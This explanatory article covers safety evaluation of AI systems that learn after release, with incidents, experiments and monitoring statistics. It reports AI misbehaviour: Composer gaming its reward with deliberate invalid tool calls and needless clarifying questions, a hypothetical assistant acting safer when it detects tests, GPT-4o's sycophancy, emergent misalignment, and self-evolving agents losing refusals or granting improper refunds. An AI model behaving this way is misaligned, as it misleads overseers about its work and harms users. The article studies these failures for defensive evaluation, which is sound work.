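# Calibrating and Benchmarking AI Systems That Keep Learning After Release

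## Systems that keep learning, and why one evaluation does not cover them

A lifelong-learning system, also called a continual-learning system, is an AI system whose behaviour keeps changing in use because it learns from experience. That experience may be a user's correction, the notes from an earlier conversation or a day's worth of accepted and rejected suggestions, and the system may keep what it learns for minutes or permanently. Such systems pose a problem for safety testing because developers and government institutes do most of their testing before release and assume the results describe the system people later use.

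That practice depends on a fixed order of work. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of internal settings that determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds to signals from others. When training ends, the developer saves one version of the weights, called a checkpoint, and freezes it. Evaluators test the checkpoint, and the developer releases it. Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that the freezing is easy to overlook and that the later steps depend on it. An institute can expect its report on a model to hold for users only because they get that same model.

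### A coding assistant that never stops training

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Normally, its developer trains it on code up to some date, freezes it and hands it to testers. During testing, CodeBot refuses to write malware and explains why. It gives limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, with warnings, and by default it writes code that follows a recognised set of security guidelines. It passes, and people use that version for months, until the developer trains, tests and releases a second one.

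Now suppose that CodeBot's weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. The model then changes without the release of a second version. Its weights in month six differ from its weights in month one, and both differ from the weights that the testers evaluated.

Ordinary use could then make the test results out of date, even without an attacker. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users, most of them honest developers trying to work, push back when it refuses. If training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot learns that pushback is usually a reason to comply, and it refuses less. It might also learn to recognize signs of a test, such as formal wording and systematic probing, and behave more cautiously when it sees them. Repeating the original tests would then make CodeBot look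 safer than it is in ordinary use. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the loss of refusals depends on a particular choice of training signal.

### Four levels of learning

CodeBot changes its weights, but a system can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) sorts systems by where they store what they have learned.

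A frozen system retains nothing from use, so the same question gets the same spread of answers no matter who asks or when. A phone app that identifies plants from photographs works this way between updates. With in-context learning, the system uses information from the current conversation, such as a user's correction to ChatGPT, but loses it when the conversation ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store that the system writes to and later reads from, so information survives from one conversation to the next, as with ChatGPT's memory feature. Parameter-based learning changes the model's weights after release. The closest to a well-known example is Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports using reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, to produce a new checkpoint as often as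 every five hours. One product can combine several of these levels.

Barez's article does not count the middle two, memory and document retrieval, as continual learning, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. He later co-authored the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which does count them. His distinction matters a great deal for repairing a system. It matters much less for judging whether an old measurement still holds, because evaluators measure outputs, and a memory can change outputs a lot. The wider definition is therefore better for questions of measurement. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates for Harvey's legal drafting agents rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests once the agents could carry lessons from one session to the next. A capability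 evaluation from before that change would badly understate what the agents can do, although nobody had to retrain the underlying model.

As of late 2026, in-context learning is standard in chatbots and agents, and storage-based learning is also widely used. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed from a list of facts that users had asked it to keep in April 2024 into a background process that reads past chats and writes memories unprompted. The 2026 version, which OpenAI designed for hundreds of millions of users, relies on that process. It also updates memories as time passes, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore later describes the trip as past. The system a person uses can therefore change between two conversations even if the person does nothing. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a similar process for agents as a research preview. Developers can let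 it rewrite the memory automatically or review each change first.

Weight updates are further behind. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning from use, but finds that memories and revised instructions are arriving much faster than routine changes to weights. Before companies let a live model alter itself, they want answers about poisoned data, forgetting and how to reverse a bad change. In January Barez thought that weight-level learning at scale was still far off for the most capable models. Google Research's Nested Learning, a design in which different parts of a network update at different frequencies, is still at the research stage. The *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, argues that no existing research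 community has made it a central concern how an agent should learn after release, or how to evaluate one that does. Learning through weight updates is therefore still mainly a research topic, with commercial exceptions in fields where feedback is plentiful and quick, most obviously coding.

### Continuous learning and periodic releases

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases and one-off fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) from their definition because neither adapts on its own from new experience. The distinction has some merit, since a release has a name and a date, and someone can run tests and block it before that date. A system that learns continuously changes without anyone deciding that it should, and an auditor has no natural boundary for judging whether the model after a million conversations is a new version.

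The line is blurry in practice, though. Each Composer checkpoint is a release that the company tests before it goes live, but there are several releases a day. MediaPost describes a startup, Trajectory, that retrains models weekly and wants to update them hourly or at every interaction. Whether a version can be evaluated in time depends on how long it stays in use compared with how long the evaluation takes. An automated benchmark might run in an hour, while red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, can take weeks. A version replaced after five hours can be benchmarked, but it will be gone before weeks of red-teaming are finished, whatever the process that produced it is called. Slow releases also cause trouble, at least for outsiders. Barez notes that AI companies disclose little about how often they update their models, so a customer cannot be sure that the model is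 the same as it was the day before.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every change ideal but infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user, so they prefer to study the paths that a system's behaviour can take. Barez worries that a system that learns from all its interactions will also learn from the tests, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. The test environments that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose partly address this problem by having evaluators suspend learning during each measurement.

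### Loss, risk and two reasons for risk to rise

To measure how much worse a system has become, evaluators start from a loss, a numerical penalty for each output. For CodeBot, the loss might be 1 when a piece of code contains a security hole and 0 when it does not. Risk is the expected value of that loss. If 20 out of 1,000 typical requests lead to insecure code, the estimated risk is 2%. The evaluators' loss can differ from the one that training reduces, and this difference causes many problems. For example, CodeBot stops refusing because its training penalises it for dissatisfying users, while the evaluators care about harmful code.

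Risk depends on the system and also on what people ask of it. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, a system has an internal state $z$, which covers its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far, and it draws its output $y$ for an input $x$ from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$. Write $D$ for the mix of inputs that users send and $\ell$ for the loss. Then the risk is

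$$R(z, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid z, x)}\big[\ell(x, y)\big].$$

$R$ is the average penalty over requests drawn at random from the current mix and answered by the system in its current state. An evaluation at release estimates $R(z_0, D_0)$, but six months later users face $R(z_6, D_6)$.

The risk can rise because $D$ has changed, which statisticians call distribution shift, or because $z$ has. $D$ can change even while a model is frozen, so an evaluation can stop being valid before the next update, contrary to what Barez writes. Distribution shift is also often the reason for letting a system change. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that help Bosch decide when its machines need maintenance, with data on 25 product configurations over five years. Each new configuration brought data that the existing model had not learned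 from, and the model also had to keep working for the older configurations, which stayed in production. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration.

To tell the two causes apart, AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* recommends running both the old and the new checkpoint on both old and current cases. Here is how that might look for CodeBot, with invented figures for the share of insecure code:

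| | Requests saved at release | Requests from month six |
|---|---|---|
| Release checkpoint | 2% | 3% |
| Month-six checkpoint | 2% | 4% |

The model is the same across the top row, so the rise from 2% to 3% comes from the requests. The requests are the same down the right-hand column, so the extra percentage point comes from what CodeBot has learned. The left-hand column shows no change, so a developer who only reran the release tests would conclude that nothing had happened, even though the risk to users had doubled.

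The comparison works only if the graders and the definition of insecure code stay fixed, and if someone has kept the release checkpoint and any memory store it had. If the right answer has changed, for example because a library's safe settings are now unsafe, a model that still gives the old answer is wrong, and the old test cases need new answers. The two causes also can't be separated perfectly. Users may ask for riskier things from an assistant that refuses less, so CodeBot's earlier behavior may partly shape the requests it gets in month six. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat this feedback from outputs to later inputs as one reason such systems are hard to predict.

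### Two meanings of calibration

A developer who finds that risk has risen will probably want to recalibrate, which can mean two things. Risk calibration means adjusting a threshold, or a limit on behaviour, so that risk stays at or below a stated level. Suppose a filter scores the danger of each CodeBot answer from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.7. If 3% of the answers that get through are insecure and the limit is 2%, the developer lowers the threshold to, say, 0.6 and measures again. Probability calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When CodeBot gives its code an 80% chance of running correctly, about 80 of every 100 such pieces of code should do so.

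Pacchiardi and colleagues use "calibration" both for monitors whose settings come from tests before release and for forecasts whose probabilities match how often the events happen. A system can have either property without the other. A monitor's cut-off can work even if a danger score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of danger. A model that gives itself a 50% chance of being right, and is right half the time, has perfectly calibrated probabilities but still makes far too many errors. Learning after release can undermine both kinds of calibration. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor set up on the release checkpoint may keep flagging inputs that the system now handles correctly, or miss kinds of failure that did not exist when its settings were chosen.

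### False alarms, missed detections and the age of the data

Reviewers still have to detect a rise in risk from only a sample of answers. Suppose they check 200 of CodeBot's answers every week. The baseline, meaning the result for the version that evaluators tested, is a risk of 2%, so the reviewers expect about 4 insecure answers. They decide to raise an alarm at 8 or more. If the risk hasn't changed, they will still reach 8 by chance in about 5% of weeks, producing false alarms. If the risk has doubled to 4%, the count will stay below 8 in about 45% of weeks, producing missed detections. Lowering the threshold to 6 cuts missed detections to about 19% but raises false alarms to about 21%.

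More data would ease the trade-off. With 2,000 answers and an alarm at 60, both error rates drop below 1%. But at 200 answers a week, reviewers need ten weeks to collect that many. The delay is the only drawback if the model is frozen and traffic is steady. But a system with a new checkpoint every five hours goes through more than 300 versions in ten weeks, each contributing only a handful of the answers. The result is a precise average over versions that have nearly all been replaced, and by the time the reviewers finish counting, users may already have a newer version that the average doesn't include.

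## What updates have done to systems in use and in experiments

Cursor has described how its Composer model learns from users and how that learning went wrong. Each training cycle begins with billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from people's sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights to increase those rewards. It then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations, including CursorBench, a benchmark built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has got significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint.

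Jackson and colleagues want to keep this five-hour cycle short so that the feedback is about the model they are training, or nearly the same one. Training on feedback about an older checkpoint is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Jackson and colleagues also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. They don't report the underlying rates or any error margins, so it is hard to judge the size of the improvement. If 10% of users sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative fall of 3.13% would lower that to about 9.7%. None of the three measures tracks harm. For example, an edit with a security hole can stay in the codebase as long as nobody notices the hole.

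### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer also learned ways to earn high rewards without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the formatted commands Composer uses to read files or use the terminal. Cursor used to discard training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so failing a hard task counted against the model only if all its calls were valid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

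The other hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Such questions are often the right response, so the behaviour would have looked reasonable in any one conversation. But nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function.

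A benchmark would have caught this only if it tested for too little editing. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for unwanted edits, where the model should answer a question without changing the code, so a model that avoided edits would do well on it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. Simulations do have this problem. Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on large numbers of synthetic tasks. But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, which it did not in either of Composer's hacks. It also assumes that users will object to a change for the worse, when they sometimes like such changes.

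### Updates and serving changes that passed their checks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users liked the new version, at least at first. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

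The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company relied on the positive test results and released it. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday usage data and feedback had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because thumbs ratings were among the things it measured, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings.

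Rewards can also change behaviour outside the setting where a developer applies them. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the reward for it taught models to talk about goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. Yet during training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when the model's own answers were used as training examples.

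After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included, and its use turned out to have risen by 175%. No evaluation score had dropped, and the rise didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI found the cause months later, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a worse habit with no telltale word could spread in the same way and take much longer to find.

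A model's behaviour can also get worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the company's serving software that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third made a compiler sometimes drop the most probable next token.

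Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on small groups of users. They missed all these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and probably also because the bad answers were a small share of the total. The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If CodeBot, from the earlier example, had a risk of 2% and gave insecure answers to half of its misrouted requests, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise its overall risk only to about 2.4%, and a weekly check of 200 answers would usually miss the change. The bug affected some users much more than the average suggests, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. After an unrelated change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic, the bug reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. User complaints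 prompted the investigation, although privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems users reported in spring 2026 to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that asked for shorter answers. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but after users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. A baseline therefore has to record the prompt, the settings and the serving software as well as the weights. During training, Cursor runs its evaluations on a fixed copy of its production software so that the results reflect what users will get.

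### Forgetting safety training

In most of these incidents several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm the update alone did. Experiments can isolate the effect of training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's refusals even when none of the new examples were harmful. Filtering the training data for harmful content does not help then, because it contains no harmful examples to remove.

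One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it had learned because new training changes the weights that the old behaviour relied on. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews a related idea, that safe models occupy a "safe basin" in the space of possible weights. Training for a new task can push a model out of the basin if the best weights for the task are not the best ones for safety. The choice of training examples may affect how wide the basin is afterwards. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training on examples with large gradients, which change the weights most, left one model in a narrow basin where small further changes made its safety collapse. Training on examples with moderate gradients left the basin about as wide as before. If that picture is right, a model could pass a safety test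 and then fail it after one otherwise harmless update.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals and tried to prevent it. They taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks. The model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 maths problems, 46.4% after programming examples, and only 6.2% after film reviews. Harmless datasets can therefore differ a lot in how much they weaken refusals.

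Their most reliable remedy was Dark Experience Replay. The developer keeps a small store $B$ of harmful requests, together with the scores $s$ that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Training on the new data $D_{\text{new}}$ then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{new}}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,s)\sim B}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - s \rVert^2\big].$$

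Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's scores with its current weights $\theta$. The first term is the usual training error on the new task (CE is cross-entropy). The second term grows as the model's scores on the stored requests move away from the safe model's, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. With 250 stored examples, compliance after the maths training was 0.5% instead of 66.0%, and the share of maths problems solved fell only from 24.8% to 22.0%.

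A method that protected important weights from change did much worse, leaving compliance at 44.8% after maths training. In a separate run on programming, it cut the model's coding score by more than half. Replay also kept compliance low when a tenth of the maths data was harmful, at 2.3% against 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model then refused 14.4% of requests that only looked dangerous, up from 1.3%.

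### Several updates in a row

A single round of fine-tuning is a poor approximation of a system that keeps learning. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used a closer one, training two small open chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three harmless tasks in a row: programming, summaries of German news and science questions. In all six possible task orders, both models complied with more harmful requests after training than before. On average, harmful compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

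The effect of an update depended on the training that came before it. When Llama was trained on science questions first, its compliance rose by 4.6 percentage points. When the same training came after the other two tasks, compliance rose by 12.9 or 21.7 points, depending on the order of those two, although Llama had scored 30.4% beforehand in both cases. With 240 test requests per measurement, chance may explain some of that spread but probably not all of it. The same data can apparently affect two checkpoints differently even if they have the same safety score, so a developer can't safely assume that an update tested on one checkpoint will have the same effect on another.

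Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two ways of training on 500 stored requests, some harmful and some harmless. The first trained the model on good example answers: refusals for the harmful requests and help for the harmless ones. The second trained it to match the original model's scores, as in Dark Experience Replay. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests it complied with | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests it complied with | Llama: harmless requests refused |
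|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| New tasks and example answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| New tasks and matching the original's scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| New tasks and both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Matching the original model's scores kept each model close to where it had started. This was good for Llama but not for Mistral, which had started out complying with half of all harmful requests. Example answers made both models much safer but also made them refuse many requests needlessly. Scores on the three new tasks barely differed between methods, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed both the loss of safety and the needless refusals.

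Looking inside the models would not have shown which was safer either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a direction in each model's internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusing. In Mistral, matching scores left this direction almost unchanged, while example answers moved it much further and produced the safer model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call one-off results "empirical analogues" for systems that learn continuously, and expect gradual learning to offer more chances for things to go wrong. The mechanism does seem to carry over, since new training can overwrite earlier learning whether it arrives in one batch or a thousand. The percentages may not carry over, because they come from small models and narrow datasets, whereas a product like Composer learns from a broad mix of requests and is evaluated after every cycle. Mixing stored safety examples into each round of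 training should still work quite well wherever a developer runs the training centrally, but it is harder to do when an agent produces its own training data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the experiments described so far, models lost a behaviour that someone had trained into them. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that narrow training can also create bad behaviour in unrelated areas. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The wider change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

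The researchers fine-tuned the model once, on data they had chosen because it was bad. An assistant that learns from accepted suggestions would also learn from some insecure code, but mixed with a great deal of good code, and the experiment doesn't show how much insecure code would cause the same effect in that mix. Still, the result gives evaluators a reason to test more than the skill an update was meant to change. Checking only CodeBot's code, for example, would miss a change in how it talks about people.

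### Agents that learn from their own work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve themselves by training on tasks they generate, saving lessons in memory, building tools or rearranging their own workflow. This is closer to continuous learning. Most of these agents were not deliberately given harmful examples.

Memory alone changed the behaviour of a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, with no change to its weights. The agent worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. When it was given these notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing the agent to use the notes only as reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

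Shao and colleagues also gave memories of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance to seven then-leading models. One medical agent, whose memories showed that reassurance got good ratings, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the models did anything unsafe in these tests without the memories, but the average unsafe rate with them was 71.8%. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

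The speed of the change varied. When models based on Qwen2.5 trained on their own generated tasks for 200 steps, safety tests every 10 steps showed a gradual decline. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then got abruptly worse at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Based on the logs, this episode seems to have triggered the drop, and a forecast from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted it. However, each measurement of the agent used only 10 test queries, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

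Even a change in how an agent picks its answers can affect safety. An automated search for better coding performance produced a workflow that generated three answers and combined them. With this workflow, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step favored more detailed answers, which are usually more harmful than vague ones when the request is harmful. In a study of tool use across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases when they reused tools they had built. This is weaker evidence about learning because Shao and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that had built no tools. The result shows that reusing self-built tools is risky, but not that the agents had become less safe over time.

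### Drops that happen during an update

These measurements were all taken at intervals, and a model may behave worse in between. Researchers in continual learning usually test a model after it finishes learning each new task. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, Matthias De Lange, Gido van de Ven and Tinne Tuytelaars instead tested after every training step. They found that performance on old tasks often fell sharply when training on a new one began, and then recovered. This temporary drop, which they called the stability gap, appeared even with replay and other methods designed to prevent forgetting, and it was larger when the new task was less like the old ones.

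They worked mainly with image classifiers, so we can't infer from their results how far a language model's refusal rate might dip. Whether users would notice a dip also depends on how the developer runs the training. Cursor's users only get finished checkpoints, so they would not encounter a drop that ended before release. A system that changes its weights while it is answering people would expose them to the drop, and tests before and after the update could both miss it. To avoid that, the developer could train a separate copy and keep the old version in service until the new one has recovered.

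## Setting the risk bound and measuring the baseline

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so it had no sycophancy result that could have stopped the release. To avoid the same problem, a developer has to decide before the first update which harms to count, how to score each output, which inputs to test on, and how much worse a later version may be than the released one.

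### Naming a harm and scoring it

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested for harms such as unauthorised transactions, excessive access and data loss. "Data loss" is adequate as a heading, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether it occurred in a session. They would disagree less about whether CodeBot deleted or overwrote work the user had not asked it to touch.

Pacchiardi and colleagues separate changes in what a system can do from changes in what it tends to do, and the two need different tests. Evaluators check whether CodeBot has got better at exploiting vulnerabilities by trying to elicit its best performance. They check whether it refuses less often by repeating the same requests and counting refusals.

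The simplest loss is the 1 or 0 already used for insecure code. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a monitoring method that only requires the loss to have a maximum. Without a maximum, an output too rare to appear in the sample could be bad enough to dominate the average. A developer can also grade harms, scoring a minor security hole 0.1 and a serious one 1, but then an update that replaces ten minor holes with one serious one leaves the risk unchanged. Using a separate loss for each kind of harm avoids this, though each loss needs its own labels.

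### The average user or the worst-off group

Suppose a tenth of CodeBot's requests involve C or C++. An update raises the risk on those from 2% to 8% and lowers it on the rest from 2% to 1.3%. Overall risk falls from 2% to 1.97%, so the update would pass a limit on average risk.

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem in software that reads medical scans. They want manufacturers to say before approval what they will do if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. A manufacturer that chose the rule after seeing the results would know which rule would let the update pass.

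Setting a limit for every group would require reviewing many more answers. If reviewers check 200 random answers a week, only about 20 will involve C or C++. Testing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. It makes more sense to pick a few groups for a stated reason and divide the false-alarm allowance among them.

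### A fixed ceiling or an allowed rise

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can handle three kinds of limit. With $R_0$ for the baseline risk, $R$ for the current risk, $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance and $c$ for a ceiling, they are

$$R \le R_0 + \varepsilon, \qquad R \le (1+\varepsilon)R_0, \qquad R \le c.$$

At a baseline of 2%, a tolerance of one percentage point and a relative tolerance of 50% both allow an increase to 3%. At a baseline of 0.01%, a tolerance of one percentage point would allow a hundredfold increase. A relative tolerance of 50% would allow an increase to only 0.015%, which few evaluators would have the resources to detect.

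An allowed rise guards against deterioration, the particular worry with a system that learns, but it accepts whatever the baseline was. Mistral 7B complied with 52% of harmful requests before Ruellan and Benavides-Prado began training it, and limiting it to a small rise from there would not have made it safe. $R_0$ also has to be defined as the risk of either the original version or the latest one. Establishing a rise also takes more data than bounding the risk itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to bound a failure rate below 1%, but that an 80% chance of telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

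A ceiling on harm requires someone to say how much harm is acceptable, and a very good system can get much worse before it reaches that limit. A ceiling suits severe harms, where the acceptable level doesn't depend on how well last year's version did.

Nobody knows $R_0$ exactly, so Podkopaev and Ramdas put an upper confidence bound on it and a lower confidence bound on the current risk. An alarm goes off only if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, however often anyone checks. Running a fresh test every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

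The size of the baseline sample therefore has a lasting effect on the alarm. If 20 of 1,000 answers are insecure, the upper bound on the baseline is 3.1%, and with a tolerance of one point the alarm is triggered only by evidence that the risk is above 4.1%. If 200 of 10,000 are insecure, that threshold falls to 3.3%. The upper bound also depends on the formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how little the losses vary, would give 6.3% for the smaller sample.

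This rule treats the risk as acceptable until the data show otherwise, so the absence of an alarm may only mean that there is little data. For a severe harm, the developer can instead treat the risk as unacceptable unless an upper bound on its current level is below the ceiling.

### Ordinary traffic or hard prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the model's answers broke the harassment policy on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. For the same model in conversations representative of ordinary use, the estimate was about 0.056% of turns, some 300 times lower. At these rates, 500 of the hard prompts would produce about 89 violations to study, while 500 ordinary turns would probably produce none.

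The extra violations that hard prompts produce are a poor guide to how the real rate of a misbehaviour will change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half. This replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while hard prompts did so in 7, about as often as a coin toss would.

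For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of one kind of reward hacking when the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the replay environment differed from the real one. A sample of ordinary use may also contain few attackers, and Kaur points out that a clean result on one population does not bound the failure rate in another unless something links the two. A specification should therefore set its main limits on ordinary traffic and use a separate set of hard prompts to test for misuse. The failure rate on those prompts should not be treated as an estimate of the rate in real use.

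### Human labels or an automatic judge

Most developers can't pay people to read every answer, so they have another language model score them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the resulting bias. For harmful outputs, let $s$ be the share that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and $t$ the share of harmless outputs that it passes (its specificity). If the true risk is $r$, the judge flags a share

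$$f = s\,r + (1-t)(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{f+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

A judge with $s = 90\%$ and $t = 97\%$ flags 4.7% of answers at CodeBot's true risk of 2%, and most of those flags are false. The second equation recovers the 2%, as long as the judge's $s$ and $t$ have not changed.

An update can change the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the new version writes in a style that lowers specificity to 95%, the corrected risk comes out at 4.3% even though the system has not got worse. If the true risk doubles but the new flaws are subtler and halve the judge's sensitivity, the corrected risk is 1.9%, which hides the increase.

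Shifts of this size do occur. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successful web-agent runs when the runs were short, but only 18–48% when they were long. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions using a judge whose error rates had been measured on only one of them, and got a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Judges are also less reliable on unclear cases. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents caught 98% of clearly severe misbehaviour in a small labelled set, but 69% of borderline cases.

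The remedy is to have people keep labeling a random sample. Suppose the judge flags 4.7% of 10,000 answers. Reviewers label 500 of them at random and find 10 insecure, but the judge had flagged 24 of those 500. The judge overstates the risk in the sample by 2.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 1.9%. This correction requires no assumption about $s$ or $t$. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, random audits kept the bias in four agents' estimated success rates below 0.3 points, while a correction with fixed error rates had a bias of up to 24.5 points. A single audited estimate still missed the true rate by about 2 points on average because of sampling error.

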